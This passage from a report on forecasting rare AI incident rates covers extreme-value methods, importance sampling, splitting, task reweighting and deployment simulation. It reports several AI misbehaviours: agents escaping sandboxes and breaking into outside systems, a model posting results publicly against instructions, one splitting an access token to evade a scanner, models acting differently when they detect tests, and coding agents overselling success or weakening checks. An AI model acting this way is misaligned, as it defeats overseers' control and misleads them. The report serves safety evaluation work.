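If the same line described every prompt, the overall incident rate would be about 1 in 750,000. Roughly 90 percent of the incidents would come from prompts rarer than 1 in 1,000, and an evaluation of 1,000 prompts would contain about one such prompt. A forecast is useful because the evaluation includes so few of these prompts, but for the same reason it is sensitive to errors in the measured values. If the second measured value had been 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 18 percent instead of 1.7 percent. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the forecast would have been about 1 in 3,000.

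### How accurate were the forecasts?

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated prompts that asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. In most tests, B was producing one specific harmful sentence, because the chance of that can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities, without repeated sampling. They compared their line with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

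| What they forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1.7 means a factor of 50. Yet forecasts of the highest value were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually decent but occasionally very wrong, and the user can't tell which from the forecast alone. In these tests, it didn't tend to underestimate the highest value. It did so 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

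Another experiment tested behavior more relevant to agents. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions for a model) and tested whether any of them led Claude to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying options in multiple-choice questions. Their estimates of the highest probability were off by only 0.06 orders of magnitude on average, or 0.19 when no system prompt in the evaluation had made the bad option more likely than not. But they caution that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does with more open-ended prompts.

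These deployments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation. A forecast from a thousand prompts to a billion would extrapolate across six. Jones and colleagues also drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same distribution and did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They point out that attackers adapt to a model and that users put it to new uses.

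### When the riskiest kind of prompt is missing

Even without such a shift, a small sample can lack the prompts that matter most. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) breaks the forecast error into three parts. The first is noise, since the top ten scores vary by chance, and it tends to make forecasts slightly too high. The second is curvature. If the tail isn't straight, the line will be too high or too low, depending on which way the tail bends. The third appears when deployment includes a rare, risky kind of prompt that the evaluation happened to lack. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

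Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, scoring each by the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest value among another 2,050. The second set was only about one order of magnitude larger than the first, well within the range where Jones and colleagues had found the method useful.

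If risk on common prompts poorly predicts risk on rare ones, a better curve won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small "fit" set and a large "deployment" set, draw the line from the fit set, and train the model to reduce the squared distance between the line and the deployment set's highest scores. A model could meet this objective by becoming predictably more dangerous. In a version without protection against this, the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent while the forecasts improved. The main method therefore ignores any part of a training signal that would raise a task's risk score.

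They tried it in two settings:

- In a password game, a small language model had to keep a secret from users who tried to extract it. The fit set had 44 prompts and the deployment set 891, and only 0.32 percent of all the prompts were strong attacks. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training, and statistical correction of the forecasts, each achieved less than a factor of 6.
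- In a gridworld, a simple simulated maze, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on traps. It had 96 fit layouts and 1,920 deployment layouts, and about 0.15 percent of layouts were full of traps. Training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but simply training the agent to perform better cut it by 15. With a statistical correction added to each, the factors were 52 and 26.

The idea seems promising, but it was tested under conditions very different from a ten-hour hacking exercise. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the new tasks were always of kinds included in training. When the fit set contained only mild attacks and deployment contained stronger ones, training still helped, but it needed samples of the stronger attacks. A better forecast also doesn't guarantee a safer model, because training against a risk score can make the score less meaningful. Schwarzer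 and Niekum checked for one version of this problem by looking for passwords leaked later in the reply, where the score couldn't detect them. In 8,064 sampled replies per model, the original model leaked 388 times and the trained one never did.

### Making failures common on purpose

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with extrapolation for estimating the probability that a random prompt would make a small model choose a particular next token. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion random prompts, lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

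The importance sampling methods searched for prompts that produced the token and corrected for the search. The extrapolation methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or outputs and estimated the token's probability from its tail. This is extrapolation within a model, unlike the extrapolation across prompts above. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat plain random sampling. Wu and Hilton give a case where importance sampling would fail. If a model computes a cryptographic hash, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

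*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) qualifies the ranking. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no examples and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer estimating the probability of a real rare event wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depends on which errors are penalized more. One extrapolation method tended to overestimate, so it did well when they penalized underestimates heavily.

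The correction itself is simple. Let P(y) be the probability that the model produces output y, and let h(y) be 1 if y is an incident and 0 if not. The incident rate μ is the sum of P(y)h(y) over all outputs. Now take a second model, called the proposal, that produces y with probability G(y). Multiplying and dividing by G(y) changes nothing:

μ = Σ P(y) h(y) = Σ G(y) × [P(y) / G(y)] × h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the proposal's outputs. We can therefore sample N outputs from the proposal and calculate:

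estimate = (1/N) × Σ w(y) h(y), where w(y) = P(y) / G(y)

The weight w reduces the influence of any output that the proposal produces more often than the original model does. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is μ, as long as the proposal can produce every incident that the original model can.

Suppose the true rate is 1 in a million, and the proposal makes every failing output 500,000 times as likely, so that half its outputs are failures. Each failure then has a weight of 1/500,000. A thousand samples from the proposal will contain about 500 failures, and the estimate will typically be within about 3 percent of the true rate. Direct sampling would need a billion runs to be as accurate.

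### When the weights explode

An unbiased estimator can still be far off nearly every time. Suppose the model can fail in two ways, A and B, and B accounts for nine tenths of the 1-in-a-million rate. The proposal produces A half the time but B only once in 100 million samples. An analyst who draws 1,000 samples will almost certainly see only A and report 1 in 10 million, which is ten times too low. About once in 100,000 attempts, B will turn up with a weight of 90, and the estimate will be 9 percent. The average of all these estimates is correct, but each one is far from the true rate. Worse, the usual error bar around the typical estimate will be narrow.

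Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of variance:

variance of the estimate / μ² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's outputs that are incidents, and D measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different kinds of failure. D is zero if it raises them all by the same factor. A good proposal fails often, with each kind of failure making up the same share of failures as in the original.

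Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build the proposal by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given question with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct sampling needs. They also found that rewording a question could change the risk by orders of magnitude. For one question, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from 1 in 200 billion to 1 in 667 with the most harmful of 25 rewordings. Their brute-force comparison used only 10,000 samples per question, too few to check the lower figure, but this sensitivity to wording makes an estimate for one prompt a poor guide to the risk of a whole product. Angell and colleagues therefore used their estimates in an extreme-value forecast for unseen questions. The forecast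 worked well, although the unseen questions were further rewordings from the same set.

Iterative unalignment, a method Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, trains the proposal instead. It adjusts a copy of the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty if the copy differs too much from the original. The penalty grows if the weights become too uneven. Training needs a surrogate, a signal that points towards the event before anyone has seen it happen. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the surrogate could be the probability of issuing a delete command.

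The tests covered 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most events were the appearance of a particular token in a short continuation, chosen because their true probabilities can be calculated precisely. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, 128 samples gave an estimate within a factor of about 15 of the truth in 95 percent of repetitions. Training the proposal took another 38,400 samples for each event. Even including this training, the method typically needed thousands of times less computing than direct sampling for events this rare.

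The method is less efficient than counting for more common events. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 390, it took 59 times as much compute as counting once training was included. Gains were also much smaller for events that required three words in any order, because the proposal had to cover all six orders. A proposal for break-ins would have to cover more than that, since an agent can usually break into a system in far more than six ways.

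### Reaching an incident in stages

A third family of methods, which statisticians call splitting, divides a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. If 1 episode in 100 reaches a worrying stage, 1 in 100 of those reaches a worse one, and 1 in 100 of those ends in an incident, the incident rate is 1 in a million. An evaluator can estimate each factor with about a thousand partial runs by copying the episodes that reach a stage and continuing each copy separately.

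*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of it to text. At fixed checkpoints, the method uses the model's internal representations to estimate how likely each partial reply is to turn harmful, and groups the replies by that estimate. It copies replies in sparsely filled groups, drops some from crowded ones, and divides each group's probability among its members. The original model generates all the text, so the evaluator doesn't need to train a separate proposal model. The estimate is unbiased however the groups are chosen, although poor groups make it noisier. The evaluator can reuse the same samples if the definition of harm changes later.

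Most splitting methods need a score for how close a run is to failure. *SCARCE* (2026) argues that policy violations have no natural score, and proposes learning the dangerous region from data. For other behaviors the score is obvious. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, studied models that generate far too much text, so they could use length as the score. Their method, RareTrap, needs only a model's replies, so it suits commercial models whose weights are secret.

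RareTrap starts with 1,000 prompts, keeps the tenth that produced the longest replies, makes small changes to them to get a new set of 1,000, and repeats. After m sets, of which the last has k replies above the target length, the estimate is:

0.1^(m − 1) × k / 1,000

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, four sets and 3,700 runs gave an estimated probability of about 1 in 3,000 that a reply would reach 20,000 tokens. For GPT-5.4, two sets gave an estimate of 1.3 percent. The provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts to Claude. If blocked prompts never produce long replies, they are structural zeros, and the rate among the remaining prompts is about 1 in 800.

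Eshra and colleagues describe RareTrap's results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of prevalence in deployment. RareTrap builds its prompts from the vocabulary of a second language model, and changing that model changes the estimates. For one Nemotron model, the estimated probability of an overlong reply was 54.5 percent with one source of prompts and 0.9 percent with another. Eshra and colleagues checked four RareTrap estimates against direct sampling and found good agreement, but did not validate the much lower probabilities that the method could in principle reach. They note that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which uses realistic prompts, loses resolution for rare events.

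### Would these methods have worked for the July incidents?

Long episodes are hardest for importance sampling. The weight for a whole episode is the product of the weights for every step, so small differences accumulate. Suppose the proposal's probabilities typically differ from the original's by 10 percent at each step, independently. After 50 steps, the effective sample size is about 60 percent of the actual sample size. After 1,881 steps, the number of actions in the Mythos 5 run, the fraction is about one in 150 million. Each action also contains many tokens, which reduces the effective sample size further.

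An evaluator can avoid this by changing which tasks the agent gets without changing the agent. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes both options for a robot that fails about once in 2,800 runs. Changing the robot's steps gives a product of weights, while changing only its starting situation gives a single weight. For agents, suppose 1 percent of tasks are impossible to solve as intended, and a developer makes them half of the campaign. Each incident in an impossible task then counts as 0.02 incidents, and each one in an ordinary task counts as 1.98. These weights don't depend on how long the episodes last.

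Splitting also suits long episodes if the evaluator can save and restart the whole environment, which is possible in a simulation but not on the real internet. Anthropic's replays of the July transcripts resemble one step of the method. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 went on to upload its malicious package estimates the last factor for one history. A full estimate would need the average of that factor over all the histories that lead to such a point, and the probability of reaching one.

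In theory, extreme-value forecasts work for long episodes, but they require a measured elicitation probability for each task. No single calculation gives the probability that a ten-hour episode will end in a break-in, so it has to be estimated from repeated runs. Running 1,000 tasks 10,000 times each would take 10 million episodes, about 70 times as many as Anthropic reviewed in July.

An unknown type of failure is a more basic problem. Every method needs a definition of the event, though the definition can be broad. "Opens a connection to any machine outside the exercise" would have covered the July break-ins without anyone foreseeing them. But even with a broad definition, the samples may not contain the situation that leads to the failure. The Opus 4.7 incident arose from a coincidence of names. An extreme-value forecast from exercises without that coincidence would have described the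 wrong tail, and a proposal trained to attack in familiar ways could have missed the incident.

None of the methods can detect a misconfigured network. In importance sampling, the environment's responses are equally likely under either model, so they cancel out of the weight. The estimated rate is for the environment as the evaluator built it. If the simulated network is sealed, the rate of break-ins is zero and the logarithm in the extreme-value score is undefined.

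| Method | What it estimates | Long episodes | Unknown failure type | Cause outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecast | Highest incident probability among n tasks like those tested | Yes, at great cost | Only if similar tasks are in the sample | No |
| Training for forecastability | The same, for the retrained model | Untested | Only kinds included in training | No |
| Importance sampling of outputs | Incident rate on a given task | Poorly | No | No |
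| Importance sampling of tasks | Average rate over a stated mix of tasks | Yes | Only with a broad definition | Only faults that someone lists and tests |
| Splitting | Incident rate on a given task or mix | Yes, with restartable environments | Partly, by rescoring saved runs | No |

### Combining an estimate with a count

These methods estimate p, the incident rate per exposed episode, for a stated kind of failure. The expected campaign count is N × p × d, where N is the number of exposed episodes and d is the share of incidents the search finds, so the estimate can be checked against the actual count. Suppose a simulation gives a rate of 1 in 100,000, an audit finds that 100,000 episodes had a route to the internet, and the search finds nearly all incidents. The expected count is then about one. If the campaign produced five, the simulation or the audit is probably wrong, since the chance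 of a count that high would be 0.4 percent. A count of zero would be little evidence against either, since it would happen 37 percent of the time even if both were right.

An analyst can also use the estimate as a prior. Yang and colleagues' estimates were accurate to within a factor of 15 in either direction. The exact 95% interval for a single observed incident, 0.025 to 5.6 events, has almost the same width, so an estimate that accurate provides roughly as much information as one incident. In the notation used earlier, an estimated rate of 1 in a million becomes a gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 1,000,000. After 500,000 exposed episodes without an incident, the average falls to 1 in 1.5 million. With one incident, it rises to 1 in 750,000. For agents, the prior should probably get less weight than that, since nobody has shown that the accuracy on single words carries over to break-ins.

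The prior should apply only to the kind of failure that the method examined. Suppose a developer estimates that a known kind of break-in happens once in 10 million exposed episodes, and has run 300,000 exposed episodes without any incident. By the rule of three, all other kinds of incident together could still happen as often as once in 100,000 episodes. Even a perfect estimate for the known kind would barely lower the upper limit on the total rate, and only more episodes without incident would bring it down.

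## What does a test rate predict for deployment?

To predict incidents in deployment from a rate estimated in tests, a developer has to adjust for two differences. Customers run many more episodes than evaluators do, which simple arithmetic can account for. They also run them on different tasks and with different safeguards. Adjusting for this second difference is called transport, and it depends on information that a test often can't supply.

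### More of the same episodes

Suppose a developer runs N more episodes of exactly the kind it has tested, each with probability p of an incident. Then:

expected incidents = Np

P(at least one incident) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table applies these formulas to the July rate of 1 in 47,002. The ranges come from the exact 95% interval for that rate.

| Future episodes | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
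|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 (0.04 to 0.6) | 19% (4 to 46%) |
| 100,000 | 2.1 (0.4 to 6.2) | 88% (36 to 99.8%) |
| 1,000,000 | 21 (4 to 62) | Over 99.9% (98.8% or more) |

For a large deployment, the chance of at least one incident is close to 100 percent at almost any plausible rate, so the expected count is more informative. Angell and colleagues apply the second formula to risky queries instead of incidents. If one query in 10,000 carries a risk above some threshold, a deployment of 10,000 queries has about a 63 percent chance of including at least one such query.

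The range of 4 to 62 is for the average over many batches of a million episodes. The count in a single batch also varies by chance. To allow for both, we can average the Poisson probability of each count over the posterior distribution of the rate. Let that posterior be a gamma distribution with settings A and B, where A is a plus the incidents already seen and B is b plus the episodes already run. The probability of k incidents in the next N episodes is:

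P(k) = ∫ [e^(−Np) (Np)^k / k!] × [B^A p^(A − 1) e^(−Bp) / Γ(A)] dp

The terms containing p combine into p^(k + A − 1) e^(−(B + N)p), whose integral is Γ(k + A)/(B + N)^(k + A). That leaves:

P(k) = Γ(k + A) / (k! Γ(A)) × (B / (B + N))^A × (N / (B + N))^k

This is the negative binomial distribution again, but the extra variation now comes from not knowing the rate, rather than from real differences between environments as in the earlier section. The mean is AN/B, and the variance is the mean multiplied by 1 + N/B.

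With the Jeffreys prior and three incidents, A is 3.5 and B is 141,006. A repeat of the July campaign would then have 0 to 10 incidents with 95 percent probability, and the next million episodes would have 5 to 59. Chance accounts for half of the variance in the repeat's count but only 12 percent in the million-episode count, and the rest comes from uncertainty about the rate. Ignoring that uncertainty makes some predictions far too confident. If the rate were exactly 1 in 47,002, the probability of no incidents in a million episodes would be about 1 in 1.7 billion. The gamma-Poisson formula, which includes the uncertainty, gives about 1 in 1,500.

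Clustering changes these predictions too. Suppose that incidents come in batches of c, because each underlying flaw affects c episodes, and that the batches are independent. The expected number of incidents is still Np, but the expected number of batches is Np/c. The chance of any incident is therefore 1 − e^(−Np/c), and the variance of the count is c times as large. For 100,000 episodes at the July rate:

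| Incidents per batch | Expected incidents | Chance of any | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 88% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 41% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 2% | 15 |

If incidents came in batches of 100, most deployments of this size would have no incidents and a few would have a hundred or more. Large batches seem plausible in deployment because millions of sessions may share the same model, standing instructions and faulty update.

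### From 1 in 47,002 to 77,655 escapes a year

Live in the Future used the first formula to apply the July rate to deployment. It estimated about 8 escapes a year for a laboratory running 1,000 test sessions a day, 777 for businesses running 100,000 sessions a day, and 77,655 for consumers running 10 million. It then multiplied each estimate by $4.88 million, IBM's figure for the average cost of a data breach, which gave $379 billion a year in the consumer case.

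There are good reasons to attempt such a calculation. At the time, Anthropic's review was the only public source with both a count of break-ins and a total. A rate that looks negligible for one session also matters a great deal at high volume. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, at the current scale of use, events that testers would almost never see will still happen after release. Someone who refuses to extrapolate may end up treating the deployment rate as zero, which is probably a worse guess than an extrapolated rate.

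Even so, the results are far too precise. If everything else about the calculation were right, the July interval alone would give a range of 160 to 2,270 instead of 777, and 16,000 to 227,000 instead of 77,655. The cost estimates are even less certain because, as the article acknowledges, nobody has data on what a breach by an AI agent costs.

The bigger problem is that the test setting differs from deployment. All the July episodes were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, while most customers want code, documents or bookings from a model with its safeguards on. The article mentions both differences, and both suggest that the deployment rate is lower.

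The third objection is that the incidents depended on a known configuration error. The article notes that a properly sealed test would have had no escapes, and counts this as another reason to think 1 in 47,002 is too high. But the error could equally make the July rate too low, because customers' agents are often online on purpose. If only a small share of the test machines were online by mistake, a typical deployed agent has far more opportunity to reach an outsider than a typical test agent had.

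We can write the three objections as factors, assuming for simplicity that they act independently:

deployment rate = test rate × exposure factor × task factor × safeguard factor

The table shows two sets of invented values. Both assume that 2 percent of test episodes were online, compared with all deployed sessions.

| | Low-risk values | High-risk values |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure factor | 50 | 50 |
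| Task factor | 1/10,000 | 1/10 |
| Safeguard factor | 1/100 | 1/2 |
| Escapes per year at 100,000 sessions a day | 0.04 | 1,900 |

The predicted rate in deployment ranges from one escape every 26 years to five a day. The July data can't narrow this range because they include no ordinary tasks and no episodes with the usual safeguards. The figure of 777 depends on the assumption that the three factors multiply to exactly 1.

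### Reweighting by kind of task

A better method divides episodes into strata, which are groups with similar tasks, tools and safeguards. Let r_s be the incident rate in stratum s, t_s that stratum's share of the test episodes and w_s its share of deployment. Then:

test rate = Σ t_s × r_s

deployment rate = Σ w_s × r_s

This is the direct standardization used earlier to compare model versions, with the deployment mix as the weights. It is equivalent to counting each test incident in stratum s as w_s/t_s incidents. If a stratum makes up 80 percent of the test but 1 percent of deployment, each of its incidents counts as one eightieth of an incident.

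In this invented example, a developer has run 100,000 test episodes and knows its customers' mix of tasks:

| Kind of episode | Incidents in testing | Share of deployment | Expected incidents per million deployed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 16 in 80,000 | 1% | 2 |
| Coding | 1 in 20,000 | 89% | 44.5 |
| Personal assistance | No tests | 10% | Unknown |

The pooled test rate is 17 in 100,000, so scaling by volume alone would predict 170 incidents per million deployed episodes. Reweighting predicts 46.5, plus any incidents in the third stratum, personal assistance. That stratum adds 5 incidents if it is as risky as coding, 20 if it is as risky as hacking, and 1,000 if one such episode in 100 goes wrong, in which case it will account for nearly all incidents in deployment. The developer never tested personal assistance, so the test results are equally compatible with all three assumptions.

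The formula fails here because t_s is zero for the third stratum, personal assistance, so the weight w_s/t_s is undefined. Without further assumptions, we know only that this stratum's incident rate is between 0 and 1. Adding more hacking or coding episodes to the test wouldn't narrow that range, but a fairly small test of personal assistance would. By the rule of three, 3,000 personal-assistance episodes without an incident would put an upper bound of about 100 incidents per million deployed episodes on the stratum's contribution, and 30,000 would lower the bound to about 10.

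The coding estimate is also weak because it is based on a single incident. The exact interval for one incident runs from 1 to 248 incidents per million deployed episodes. Reweighting puts most of the weight on ordinary tasks, where developers have usually seen the fewest incidents.

In July's case, reweighting can't produce an estimate at all if strata are defined partly by whether the safeguards are on. All 141,006 episodes then belong to strata that ordinary customers never use, and the test includes none of the strata they do use. An analyst has to find the safeguard factor from some other experiment.

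### When a stratum is missing

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) compares this problem with the rules for automated driving. Engineers evaluate a driving system for particular places, roads, weather and traffic, which together are called its operational design domain. Extending the result to other conditions takes more evidence, so the domain is part of the safety claim. An incident rate for agents needs the same kind of limit, such as "1 in 47,002 hacking exercises without safeguards" rather than "1 in 47,002 sessions".

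A developer can miss a stratum even if it samples its tests from real use. Suppose that a risky kind of task makes up a share ε (epsilon) of all episodes. Schwarzer and Niekum give the probability that a test of m episodes contains none of these tasks while a deployment of N episodes contains at least one:

P = (1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If one task in 500,000 is of this kind, a random sample of 141,006 episodes has a 75 percent chance of including none, but a deployment of 10 million episodes will almost certainly include about 20. Whether any of the 20 leads to an incident depends on how risky those tasks are.

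OpenAI found an untested stratum when it let employees use a model built to work alone for very long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing tests had not captured. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that obstacle. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it later.

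OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. A small monitored release like this is a useful sample because its tasks, tools and safeguards are close to those in full deployment. It can show that a stratum exists, though it is too small to detect very rare incidents.

Reweighting also assumes that r_s is the same in testing and in deployment. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) calls this a stationarity assumption and points out that it fails if a model follows one policy when it detects a test and another when it doesn't. A model that behaves well in testing could then behave very differently in deployment. No choice of strata fixes this, because every episode in the data comes from a test.

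### How much does the harness matter?

A deployed model runs with a system prompt and a harness, the software that supplies its tools and controls what it can do with them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt.

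This is the most direct published evidence on the safeguard factor, because the tasks stayed the same while the harness and prompt changed. It suggests that a rate measured in a bare research setup can be far higher than the rate in a finished product. Reducing the July rate by a factor of 100 would give about 1 in 4.7 million, even for hacking tasks.

However, the technical report leaves out most of what an analyst would need, including the number of runs and the two rates, and "can" suggests that the drop was smaller in some conditions. A later passage attributes a reduction of this size to the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and calls the experiments preliminary. Measuring such a large drop also takes many runs. If a model attacked in half of its runs with the research setup and in 1 of 200 with the production setup, the true production rate could be anywhere from 0.013 to 2.8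 percent. Even if we knew the research rate exactly, the reduction could be anywhere from 18-fold to 4,000-fold.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which AISI tested the model in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Changing the prompt alone reduced the rate 30-fold, with a rough 95% interval from 7-fold to 120-fold.

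If a few sentences can change the rate this much, deployment has to be treated as a range of settings. A developer controls the prompt in its own app, but business customers who connect to a model directly usually write their own prompts and build their own harnesses. Some of those setups may be closer to a research environment than to ChatGPT. A forecast should therefore also stratify deployment by harness, which requires knowing how many customers use each kind.

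### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has also tried to remove the mismatch between test and deployment by building tests from real use. The method is called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in these steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed.
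2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and use another model to measure how common each known kind is.
5. After release, measure the same behaviors in real conversations and compare them with the forecast.

The sample has the same strata as deployment, in the same proportions, so it needs no reweighting. The remaining assumptions are that users will behave as they did with the old model and that the simulation reproduces the model's real environment.

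In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models to track 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about tool use. Their median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Any forecast now available for break-ins is far less accurate, since the task factor alone could be off by a factor of a thousand.

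The simulation was also good at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. The main comparison was with OpenAI's existing test set of difficult prompts, which covers only disallowed content. In the 13 cases where the real rate for such content changed by at least half, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92 percent) and the difficult prompts 7 times (54 percent). The gap is less certain than it looks, because there are only 13 cases and some involve the same behavior in successive models.

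A much simpler forecast did surprisingly well, though. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a forecast that each behavior would be exactly as common as in the previous model. The simulation was better for only 11 of 20 behaviors, and its average score was no better. It was better mainly for behaviors whose rates changed substantially (8 of 11). Developers most need to know about these behaviors, but nobody can tell in advance which they will be.

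The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, not to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for chatbots, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. It is more worrying for break-ins, because the July incidents depended on a detail of the environment that nobody had noticed.

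A rate can drift even when the model doesn't change. In the same data, the rate of a typical behavior varied more while a single model was deployed than between successive models, partly because OpenAI kept updating the system prompts.

### Why simulation doesn't reach the rarest incidents

The rarer an event is, the harder it is to measure with deployment simulation. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of containing even one.

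Detecting a new kind of failure takes more data than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new behavior that appeared at least ten times. They calculated that, with about 700,000 sampled replies, it could reliably rule out only new behaviors more common than about 1 in 35,000. A behavior that occurred in 1 of every 47,002 replies would fall just below that limit. (An agent's episode can include hundreds of steps, so a rate per reply isn't directly comparable with July's rate per episode.)

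The study's rare behaviors show this loss of resolution. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 cases per 100,000 replies, an 18-fold increase. The simulation correctly predicted a rise, but only from 0.7 to 1.3.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools change the systems they act on. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict, while a fake system may behave unrealistically. OpenAI has a second model simulate the tools' responses. This model is given the original run, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past tool responses. In a test on about 120,000 runs by employees' coding agents, a judge that had to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have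 the extra information, the judge chose the simulated run 11.6 percent of the time.

A simulation built from real conversations also seems less likely to alert the model that it is being tested. Asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100 percent of traditional evaluations. This supports the stationarity assumption for chat, but the evidence for agents is weaker. In OpenAI's later simulation of coding work by GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

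Outside researchers can't sample a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, still small enough to tell common problems from rare ones. There is no comparable evidence for agents yet.

### Are break-ins unlikely in ordinary use?

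Anthropic believes Claude is unlikely to act as it did in these incidents when ordinary customers use it and nobody has told it to attack anything. The incidents offer some support for this, since all of them began with an instruction to break into something and the models pursued only the exercise they had been given. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Anthropic's tests, described earlier, also suggest that its product safeguards would have stopped at least the three July incidents.

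This argument concerns the cause of the incidents and doesn't include a rate for ordinary use. The sandbox test described earlier also weakens it, because Mythos 5 tried to escape 59 percent of the time without any instruction to hack. To get a rate for ordinary use, we would have to multiply that figure by the share of real coding tasks that are impossible in the same way, and nobody has published that share. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape, so the rate may also depend on which model customers use.

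The false homicide tip is another reason for caution, since Claude sent it while practising tasks on ordinary webpages. Claude had no instruction to attack, and the tip affected real people, though it wasn't a break-in. Anthropic's claim therefore seems reasonable for break-ins but less so for harm to outsiders in general. Anthropic describes building evaluations that represent how a model behaves in deployment as an open research problem.

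### Rates measured in real use

The most direct way to learn a deployment rate is to measure it in deployment. Zhang (2026) did this for Transluce in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, using about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. A language model judged each session for two behaviors. One was overselling success, such as announcing that every test had been converted after deleting one. The other was monitor evasion, meaning the agent weakened checks on its work without permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight into a live product.

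| Source of sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public dataset | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
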